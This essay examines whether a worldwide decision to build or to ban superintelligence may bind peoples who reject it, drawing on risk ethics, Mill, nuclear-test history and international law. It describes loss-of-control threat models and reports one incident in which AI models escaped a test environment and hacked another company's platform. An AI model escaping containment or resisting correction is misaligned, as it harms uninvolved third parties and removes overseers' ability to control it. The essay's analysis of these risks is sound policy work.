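# Whether a global decision about superintelligence may be imposed on peoples who reject it

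## The two decisions and the countries that would object

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within about a decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes rushing to build it. Governments could let the companies go ahead or agree to forbid it. If anyone builds superintelligence, every country faces the danger, including those that objected, while if the world forbids it, countries that wanted the benefits go without them. The question is when, if ever, either decision may be imposed on a people that rejects it.

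The US government now uses nearly the same word for something much broader. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "super intelligence" instead, though Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. The new name covers all AI, even spam filters, but the dispute over a ban concerns only the far more capable systems that the companies aim to build.

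### What each decision involves

A decision to build is a choice, by one state or many, to develop superintelligence or to let someone else develop it. Allowing development counts because private companies do much of the work, and a government that could stop them but does not has also made a choice. A prohibition, or ban, is a worldwide rule against developing superintelligence that is either permanent or lasts until the world meets stated conditions.

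*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a detailed draft of a ban. The institute expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. The draft proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. It would outlaw training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ceiling is below what developers had already done. The draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms and forbid anyone to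 keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Under such a ban, people could go on using the AI they already have. But their country would lose superintelligence and much of the progress leading up to it from today's models, and it would have to let inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the forgone AI capabilities, along with losses to industry and financial markets and some added risk of authoritarian abuse, but judge the alternative worse.

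### Why neither decision stays at home

The main danger in building superintelligence is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and humans can no longer correct it or switch it off. Scher and colleagues trace this danger to the way developers make current models. Instead of writing a model's goals by hand, developers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will act in a situation unlike its training. They argue that a superintelligence that came out of this process with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, and that extinction would plausibly follow, either because the system intended it or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

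Whether this would happen is in dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This does not show that the methods will fail. There is much less doubt about who would be affected. A people with no AI company, no data centre and no vote in the country that built the system would face the same catastrophe as the builders. Outsiders have already been harmed on a small scale. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI model-sharing platform of Hugging Face, a separate company that was not running the test.

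A ban affects other countries for a different reason. It fails if one capable state stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the most advanced current AI is from superintelligence. But on any plausible numbers, a pause limited to willing countries would buy time and then give the lead to a country that refused.

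This sets a ban apart from most treaties. Under the principle of state consent, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a ban cannot safely let a state opt out if it could build superintelligence or would host others who could. The draft from Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China on the founding executive council and relies on nearly all other states joining, with economic sanctions available against those that refuse. The two countries would thus write the rules for most of the world's governments.

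The table sets out what each decision means for a people that accepts it and for one that does not.

| | A people that accepts the decision | A people that rejects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds | Gains the benefits, probably the largest share if it hosts the builders. Runs the risk of lost control by its own choice. | Runs the same risk without having chosen it. May gain some benefits later, on terms that the builders set. |
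| The world prohibits | Gains protection from the risk. Loses benefits that it was willing to give up. | Gains the same protection without having asked for it. Loses benefits that it wanted, and must admit inspectors. |

Danger and protection affect people in both columns. Benefits may not, because those who control a superintelligence can decide whom to share it with. The same people can also appear in the right-hand column twice. For example, a government that wants superintelligence for itself might object as strongly to a ban as to a rival building it.

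### Legitimacy, wisdom and popularity

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. A legitimate decision can still be foolish. If an elected parliament passes a bad budget, its citizens still owe the taxes. A decision can also be wise and popular but illegitimate. If one country sent troops to shut down its neighbour's coal plants, the air might improve and most of the world might applaud, but the neighbour could still reasonably ask who gave the invader the right. Similarly, an argument that superintelligence is too dangerous to build needs a further premise to establish that anyone may stop a country that disagrees. An argument that superintelligence would cure most diseases also needs one to establish that anyone may build it over the protests of those at risk.

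The decision would be imposed on a dissenting people, meaning a political community that rejects it. The community's government may or may not speak for it.

Arguments about what such a people must accept draw on three older ideas. Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and development. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the group that chose the activity, such as factory smoke that drifts over the next town. John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and never for their own good. These ideas conflict here because self-determination protects a people's choices about its own affairs, and a choice with large externalities is no longer only its own affair. Opponents of building superintelligence make this argument about the risk, and opponents of a ban can also make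 it about the medicines and growth they would lose because of other countries' caution.

### The dispute from October 2025 to November 2026

No government has put either decision to the world as a whole. But people with influence over both have taken conflicting public positions.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a petition to ban the development of superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories had widely different politics. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside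 Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference is slight for anyone who wants to build before the conditions are met. Those conditions concern wisdom (is it safe?) and popularity (do people want it?). Only the second bears on legitimacy, and its wording leaves open the hard question of whose public has to agree. The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the petition. If American approval were enough to lift the ban, Americans would be accepting a risk on everyone else's behalf. Requiring every public to approve would let any one of them keep the ban in place for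 all the rest.

Some legislators have since taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented one that would ban superintelligence permanently (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett, 2026). These national bills would bind nobody abroad even if they passed.

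Governments acting together have asked for less. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries at launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission. More joined, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as 21 countries plus the Commission.

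The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and to independent evaluation, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. They want all this done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", so here the worry about countries left without the benefits came from leaders who favour more control.

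Roytburg reported that neither the United States nor China backed the appeal. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he calls a hoax, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins. He denied both that the danger is serious and that an international body should have control. A government could accept that the danger is serious and still object to international control.

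The president does not speak for everyone in his country, as the Sanders bill shows, or even for the companies he was defending from regulation. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but wanted much more, including an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

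The next text came from Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Neither list includes the United States or China. The signatories called the risks and opportunities of frontier models "inherently global" and promised shared evaluation methods and incident reporting. Developers committed to building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. Governments recognised a need for legal rules on who answers for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Such cross-border harm is an externality, though the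 declaration does not use the term. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

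- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Call for Control, the Paris declaration and the proposed Compact all assume that companies will go on developing frontier AI. These intergovernmental texts call for testing, reporting and some means of intervening, but not for a ban. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI. Read strictly, it would forbid building a superintelligence for now if nobody can show that humans would keep control of it, but Burnham did not draw that conclusion. It is also hard to infer from these events which countries would support an actual ban. Trump's speech makes American refusal likely under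 his government. China's absence from the lists is much weaker evidence that it would refuse, since a state can stay out of a declaration for many reasons.

### Five positions

Five answers to the question of who may impose a decision on whom recur below. A person can consistently hold some of them together.

- Nobody may build superintelligence without the consent of everyone whom it would put at risk.
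- A ban may bind even the countries that reject it, because building endangers people outside their borders.
- A state may build over the objections of others, who have no general veto over risky activities that promise large benefits.
- A people may refuse a ban, because the right to decide its own development includes the right to decide which technologies to pursue.
- Neither builders nor prohibitors may impose their own answer, and only a procedure in which the dissenters had a fair part can bind them.

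## Why some hold that building needs the consent of everyone at risk

Some people hold that nobody may build superintelligence without the agreement of everyone it would endanger. Their argument has four steps.

1. Each person has a presumptive right that others not put them at risk.
2. Building superintelligence puts everyone at risk.
3. The builders have asked hardly anyone.
4. So building wrongs the people at risk, even if it turns out well.

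The right in the first step comes from *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004). It is a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm to one's health or property from other people's actions. "Presumptive" (Hansson writes "prima facie") means that the right holds unless something overrides it. Hansson calls the question of when others may override it the exemption problem, and most of the disagreement about consent is about how to answer it.

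The case for requiring consent rests on the difference between taking a risk and imposing one. Someone may be foolish to gamble her own life for a fortune, but she wrongs a stranger if she gambles his life instead. Risk analysts usually miss this difference because they add up everyone's expected benefits and harms and approve whatever has a positive total. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, so a manager who only minimised expected deaths would send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

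The builders of superintelligence would run the same risk as everyone else, but they would have chosen it, and many of the others would not even know about it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk. They conclude that fairness entitles her to compensation through a reasonable share of the benefits if things go well. Those who say building needs consent go further, because they hold that compensation is no substitute for asking her first.

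In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares AI builders to a taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström likens the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He notes that the cases differ in three ways. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are far larger, and the driver asks his passengers before taking the risk, while Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk.

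Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. The difference in stakes supports this less clearly than he suggests. Five minutes are worth almost nothing, whereas advanced AI might save many lives, so refusing the AI company means giving up more than refusing the driver does. The point about asking is much stronger. The builders also can't claim to be unaware of the danger, since Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI.

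OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay, and no catastrophe followed. Supporters of the consent argument say this does not show that the release was acceptable, because an action can wrong people without harming them. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a very heavy load over a bridge without reinforcing it, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse, and the bridge holds. If only the outcome counted, she would have acted rightly, which few people would accept. Judging actions only by their outcomes would also make ethics useless as a guide, because nobody could know what was right until afterwards. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, reaches the same view about drunk driving and carelessly stored explosives without assuming that people have rights, so readers who are sceptical of rights can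 still accept most of the argument.

The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is a harder example. Häggström recounts that some of the physicists worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but the consent argument has to measure risk by what the people in charge knew at the time, and by that measure they gambled with everyone's life. The size of the doubt also matters. Neither GPT-5's safe release nor the fact that Altman asked nobody shows whether the risk was large enough to need permission. The argument is therefore stronger against superintelligence than against any model that companies have released so far.

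Knutsson says that imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is severe, the person in danger has not agreed, someone else makes the decision, and someone else gets the benefit. For the girl in Azerbaijan, building superintelligence meets the first three conditions and may meet the fourth. He adds that the purpose matters. A driver may speed past pedestrians to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to increase someone's pleasure. The builders could reply that a superintelligence that cured diseases would resemble the drive to hospital. Some of them would infer that people would agree if asked, but those people would still not have consented.

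### If everyone has a veto

The main objection is that a rule of universal consent would forbid far too much. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies there. Hansson points out that if driving required the actual consent of everyone it endangered, each resident could stop every driver, and the drivers could stop the residents from heating their houses with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Larger projects such as a dam, an airport or a vaccine factory would be even harder to approve, because they affect thousands of people and at least one of them will say no. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich.

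Requiring less than unanimity, such as a majority vote or a government's approval, would still expose some people to a danger they had refused. Häggström cites Hansson's view that this can no longer be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Supporters of the consent argument therefore have to choose between giving everyone a veto, which would forbid almost all large projects, and letting builders endanger people who refused, which the argument was meant to rule out.

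Informed consent works in medicine because patients decide about their own bodies, so if one patient refuses an operation, the next can still have it. Nobody can opt out of superintelligence in that way, so one refusal would decide the matter for everyone. Hansson has two further objections to extending informed consent from medicine to engineering. It is often unclear who is affected, and people are asked to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have helped to shape it. The first objection largely does not apply to superintelligence, since everyone alive is affected, though infants cannot answer. The second applies fully, because a worldwide yes-or-no vote on one company's plan would give voters no part in choosing the safety measures or deciding how to share the profits.

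Giving the veto to nations instead of individuals would make the rule easier to apply, because about 190 governments would have to agree rather than 8 billion people. But any one government could still block the project or demand a lot in return for agreeing. And a government that agreed might not represent its people, especially minorities with no say in it.

A better reply is to limit the veto to projects that might kill everyone. Cars, dams and airports carry no such risk, so ordinary life could go on. This answers the objection that a veto would halt all progress, but it creates two new difficulties.

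A rule requiring the consent of everyone at risk needs a probability below which no permission is necessary, because almost any action has some minute chance of contributing to a global disaster. Hansson takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights offers no natural threshold of this kind. Something outside the theory of rights would have to determine how much danger is tolerable.

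The other difficulty is that 8 billion people will never agree unanimously on anything, so requiring everyone's consent amounts to a permanent ban. Some supporters of the consent argument may accept that, but then there is no point in asking people, because everyone knows the answer beforehand. They could argue more directly that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build.

### A fair exchange of risks

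Hansson looks for an exemption that respects each person and still allows traffic, and he reaches it by correcting the flaws in a series of simpler rules. He does not conclude that people may endanger one another whenever the total benefits are large enough.

Hansson allows people to impose the same risk on one another if each of them benefits overall. If a greater benefit were enough to justify a risk, people could sacrifice one person for another's gain, as in the case of the repairman. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would rule out driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson's condition permits driving because the pedestrian gains from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive.

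He then extends this to different risks. One factory pollutes a neighbourhood where nobody uses its product, while another factory, far away, makes something that people in this neighbourhood do use. Through long chains of this kind, people exchange one danger for another and all may gain. But such a system can be unjust even if everyone gains. Hansson imagines a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in comfort. Under his final rule, people may expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of shared risk-taking that leaves her better off, where "fair" means that she gets a just share of the gains.

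Under Hansson's rule, someone who imposes a risk must justify exposing a particular person to it, whereas a risk analyst asks whether the total danger is acceptable. Hansson calls this person Ms. Smith, but the rule applies equally to the girl in Azerbaijan.

Building superintelligence might well work to her advantage, and so pass this test. She could expect to gain more than she risked if the danger were small and the new medicines reached her village. But both conditions are in dispute, and she has no control over either.

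Fairness is a greater obstacle. No treaty obliges the builders to give anything to a person they put at risk, and whoever controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to make them keep a promise. That person could end up slightly better off while a few companies and their home countries took nearly everything, which would be Hansson's unjust society on a world scale.

The risks are also mostly one-sided. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, but the girl's village does nothing that could wipe out San Francisco. A defender of building could reply that other risks should count in the exchange. Azerbaijan exports oil and gas, whose emissions add to the climate risks of Californians, and its villagers may use medicines whose manufacture pollutes somewhere else. Hansson's rule permits trades between different kinds of risk, but accepting a chance of extinction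 in return for the right to cause ordinary pollution would be a strange trade.

People can correct a system of exchange over time. A town that finds its traffic too deadly can lower the speed limit, and a person who does badly from one project may do well from the next. Hansson makes the related point that good and bad luck even out across thousands of road accidents but not in a nuclear war. If humans lost control of a superintelligence, nobody would be able to renegotiate.

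On present terms, building superintelligence would fail Hansson's test. It could pass only if the builders showed that the danger was small, a binding agreement guaranteed every country a substantial share of the benefits, and those countries had a real part in setting the safety rules. A single objector could not then block the project. This standard gives supporters of universal consent less than they asked for, but it is much easier to defend. Under it, each person has a claim to fair terms, which the builders have to meet before they start.

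### Consent by election

Häggström also gives up the individual veto but replaces it with democratic approval. He argues that the companies should not proceed without legitimate collective consent from the population at large. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central campaign issue and voters understood it well. In August 2025 he found that none of these conditions had been met.

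The risk of extinction is only one of his reasons for such a vote. He also expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform every part of society. A factory worker who thinks talk of rogue machines is nonsense could still want a vote on whether someone automates her job.

Calling the result consent overstates it, because the people who lose the vote have not agreed to anything. Whether a majority may bind them depends on the fairness of the procedure. A more serious problem is that elections are national. If Americans voted to build after a perfectly informed campaign, the villagers in Azerbaijan would still have had no vote. It is hard to see how the authority an election gives a government to risk its own citizens' lives could extend to the lives of foreigners. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States and then binding international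 agreements, but he does not say whose approval would count as the world's.

### Three objections to other people's experiments

Disputes of this kind are older than AI. In three earlier cases, people objected to experiments that others were conducting or planning without their consent.

The United States carried out 67 known nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, according to the UN human rights office's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). From 1947 it governed the islands as a UN trust territory, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health. Before the first test, American officials asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". Radioactivity still keeps the community from living there. Just Security's *A Human Rights Approach to Nuclear Regimes* notes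 that it is disputed whether the Bikinians consented. If they did, they agreed to a short absence without being told that it might last for generations.

On 1 March 1954 the largest American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, spread fallout over inhabited atolls, where children played in debris that looked like snow. That spring Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations, with 111 signatures, for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, they asked the Americans to take all possible precautions, move people out of danger first and pay for what they lost. They therefore accepted that a great enough benefit to humanity might override their objection.

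The United States agreed to the precautions but refused to stop the tests. The US State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954), a text drafted for the American reply, said that careful study had found the tests necessary for "general peace and security". The United States detonated its next bomb a week after the islanders submitted their petition, according to OHCHR.

The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal. Seven members voted down India's draft, according to Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. One of them was the United States, the country the petition complained about. The Council instead adopted a text from Belgium, France and Britain by nine votes to three. It left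 the Americans to decide whether further tests were necessary, and recommended precautions so that no inhabitants would be in danger again.

After a second petition in 1956, the Council reaffirmed its position, and the United States conducted 49 more tests. In Hansson's terms, the Council let the United States grant itself the exemption it wanted. A claims tribunal later assessed the damage at more than $2.3 billion but had a fund of only $150 million, and OHCHR found that no claimant has received full compensation. The United States says it has paid the affected communities about $850 million in all.

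Australia and New Zealand were also among the seven that voted against India's draft. On 9 May 1973, both took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied the court's jurisdiction and refused to appear, according to the court's overview of the two cases, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*. On 22 June, by eight votes to six, the court made an interim order in Australia's case that, until it reached a decision, France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France) (Interim Protection)*, 1973). New Zealand obtained a similar order. France ignored the court, according to NZHistory's *World Court condemns French nuclear tests*.

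Judge Louis Ignacio-Pinto also raised the veto objection when he dissented from the court's interim order, asking whether Australia's will alone could take away France's right to test. The French judge, André Gros, later accused Australia of a double standard because it had approved and taken part in earlier British and American tests. That complaint about Australia is fair, but it does not show that France was entitled to expose Australians to fallout.

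The court never answered the question, because in December 1974 it found, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim no longer had any object (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974). France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. It then moved its tests underground and continued them in French Polynesia until 1996. The people of French Polynesia lived closest to the explosions, but they could not have brought the case, because only states can sue in that court. A rule that gave only governments the right to consent would leave out people in the same position.

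In the third case, the objectors stopped an experiment that was almost harmless. SCoPEx was a Harvard University project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by scattering reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The researchers planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, in the homeland of the indigenous Saami people. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami, and argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop without broad international agreement.

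At the end of March the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish company that was to launch the balloon called off the flight. It never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The Saami Council worried less about the balloon than about where such experiments would lead. Objections to AI development often take the same form. Each new model may be safe enough by itself, but the critics are trying to stop the series before it reaches superintelligence.

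Whether the objectors succeeded depended little on how much danger they faced. The Marshallese had already suffered burns and hair loss from fallout when they asked the Americans to stop, whereas the Kiruna flight would probably have hurt no one. But the Harvard team depended on a Swedish launch company and on its own advisers, and both took the objection seriously. The United States and France controlled their test sites and needed nobody's permission. An AI company that trains its models at home is in much the same position, since it needs nothing from a village in Azerbaijan.

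## Why some hold that a ban may bind countries that reject it

If a village cannot stop an AI company by refusing permission, other governments might stop the company on the village's behalf. Supporters of a worldwide ban think governments may do this even when the company's own country objects. They start from the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill published in 1859 as a rule for individuals. Their argument depends largely on whether the principle also applies between countries.

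### From persons to peoples

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may step in before an act has harmed others. Where an act carries "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public, he wrote, it is "taken out of the province of liberty" and becomes a matter for morality or law. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though no one should be punished simply for being drunk.

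The extension to countries takes five steps.

1. A person's liberty does not cover acts that put others at definite risk.
2. Self-determination protects a people for the same reason that liberty protects a person, which is that the choice concerns its own affairs.
3. So self-determination does not cover acts that put other peoples at definite risk.
4. Building superintelligence puts every other people at such a risk.
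5. So other peoples may prevent it, even if the builders' country objects.

Mill came close to comparing a community with a person when he discussed the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert and practised polygamy. He detested polygamy, but he opposed those in England who wanted to send an expedition against it, and denied that any community "has a right to force another to be civilised". His conditions were that the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave and "commit no aggression on other nations".

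Aggression normally means an attack, and a country that builds superintelligence to cure diseases isn't attacking anyone. Supporters of a ban therefore have to replace Mill's limit for communities, which permits interference against aggression, with his wider limit for persons, which permits it to prevent harm to others. That seems reasonable, since fallout that drifts over a border is just as deadly when the harm is unintended.

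It is less clear that the risk is "definite", because nobody knows how probable a catastrophe is. Mill contrasted definite risks with "merely contingent" injuries to society, where someone breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person but himself. An example is someone who ruins his own health and so becomes less useful to society. On this reading, a risk is definite if one can say who would suffer and how, and extinction easily qualifies. But "definite" could also mean well established, in which case the argument for a ban depends on the strength of the evidence of danger, which experts dispute.

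Mill warned that a probability of damage to others does not always justify interference, although nothing else can. The winner of a competitive examination, for example, harms the losers, and society rightly allows it. So the conclusion has to be weaker than the fifth step suggests: other peoples may prevent the building of superintelligence if prevention would do more good than harm.

Mill wrote that if people used poisons only for murder, it would be right to prohibit their manufacture and sale. But people also need them for innocent purposes, so he preferred to have sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose in a register. An opponent of a ban could say that superintelligence, like poison, is dangerous in some hands and useful in others.

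There are two replies to the argument that superintelligence should be registered, as Mill proposed for poisons, rather than banned. The first is that a register deters a poisoner because the police can check it after a murder, whereas nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. The second is that if nobody can yet control a superintelligence, nobody can yet use one for an innocent purpose, whatever they intend. The second reply is more important, but it is a claim about engineering, and someone who rejects it can accept everything Mill wrote and still prefer the register.

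The harm principle also rules out justifying a ban on the ground that it would save the dissenters' own lives. Mill thought a person who knew a bridge was dangerous should be free to cross it. A country could likewise accept the danger to itself, so only the danger to outsiders can justify stopping it.

### Mill had a society to appeal to

Mill wrote that a person who harms others is answerable to them "and if need be, to society as their protector". Society here means a public authority over both parties, with laws made beforehand and courts to apply them. States have no such authority above them. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, can each veto them.

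Supporters can point out that Mill did not always require authority to intervene, since he let "even a private person" stop somebody who is evidently preparing a crime. But a passer-by who wrestles a knife from an attacker enforces a law that already exists, acts for a few minutes, and can be made to explain himself to a court. Enforcing a ban for decades, with inspectors in data centres, is much more like governing. Mill also thought the power to prevent crimes was far easier to abuse than the power to punish them, because almost any freedom can be said to make some crime easier.

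The lack of a world authority also weakens the case of a country that wants to build superintelligence. Nobody authorised it to endanger the rest of the world, and if every state were free to do so because there is no common government, the people with the least power would have no protection. This is a good answer to a country that claims a right to be left alone, but it does not establish who may stop that country, or why it should obey those particular states.

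### The deaths that a national calculation leaves out

A government deciding whether to build has a reason to judge badly, even if it is honest and well informed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million.

A country with 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share, would bear 3.2 million of them. If its government counts only its own citizens when it weighs harms and benefits, it ignores the other 76.8 million, an externality that makes up 96% of the loss.

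This percentage is the same whatever risk we assume. At a risk of 0.01%, 32,000 of the 800,000 expected deaths would be in the country, and at 10%, 32 million of 800 million would be, so the country would ignore 96% of the deaths in both cases. The percentage does depend on the country's population. China and India each have between 17% and 18% of the world's people, so either would ignore a little over 82% of the deaths, while a rich state of 8 million people would ignore 99.9%.

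However, ignoring foreigners makes a government too willing to build only if foreigners get less than their share of the benefits. Suppose the new medicines would save 10 million of the country's own citizens. Counting only its own citizens, the country gains 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 million lives. If it keeps the medicines to itself, the world loses 80 − 10 = 70 million. But if everyone gets them on the same terms, they save 250 million people, and the world gains 250 − 80 = 170 million. In that case, the government would reach the same answer whether it counted only its own people or everyone.

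The externality argument is strongest against builders who would keep the benefits of superintelligence or charge heavily for them. There is some reason to assume they would, since it may be impossible to hold the owners of a superintelligence to a promise to share. Opponents of a ban can make the same argument against governments that adopt one, because those governments ignore the medicines that other countries would go without. This reply works only if a lost benefit counts as a harm.

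These sums add up expected deaths, the method Hansson criticised for overlooking who imposes a risk on whom. Supporters of a ban do not have to accept this method, only that a government is a poor judge of a gamble when most of the possible victims live in other countries.

### What international law already requires

The no-harm rule is the closest equivalent to Mill's principle between states. It requires a state to take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm abroad. The rule goes back to a dispute over sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which had drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be a source of fumes that do serious injury in another, if there is clear and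 convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct but let the smelter keep operating, with controls on its emissions.

The Trail Smelter ruling is of limited use against superintelligence, because the damage there had already occurred and experts could measure it. Later texts also address damage that has not yet happened. The Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, affirms that states may exploit their own resources but must not damage the environment beyond their borders. It also states the precautionary principle, which holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

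In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on preventing hazardous activities in one country from harming others. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers would describe the danger from superintelligence. Under the articles, a state must authorise such an activity beforehand, assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. If the consultations fail, the state may still go ahead, provided it takes the other countries' interests into account. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty.

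The rule's largest extension came in July 2025, in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The court applied the rule to climate change, although several governments had argued that it did not fit a problem that has many causes and affects the whole planet. The opinion helps supporters of a ban, because superintelligence also threatens everyone at once, not just the country next door.

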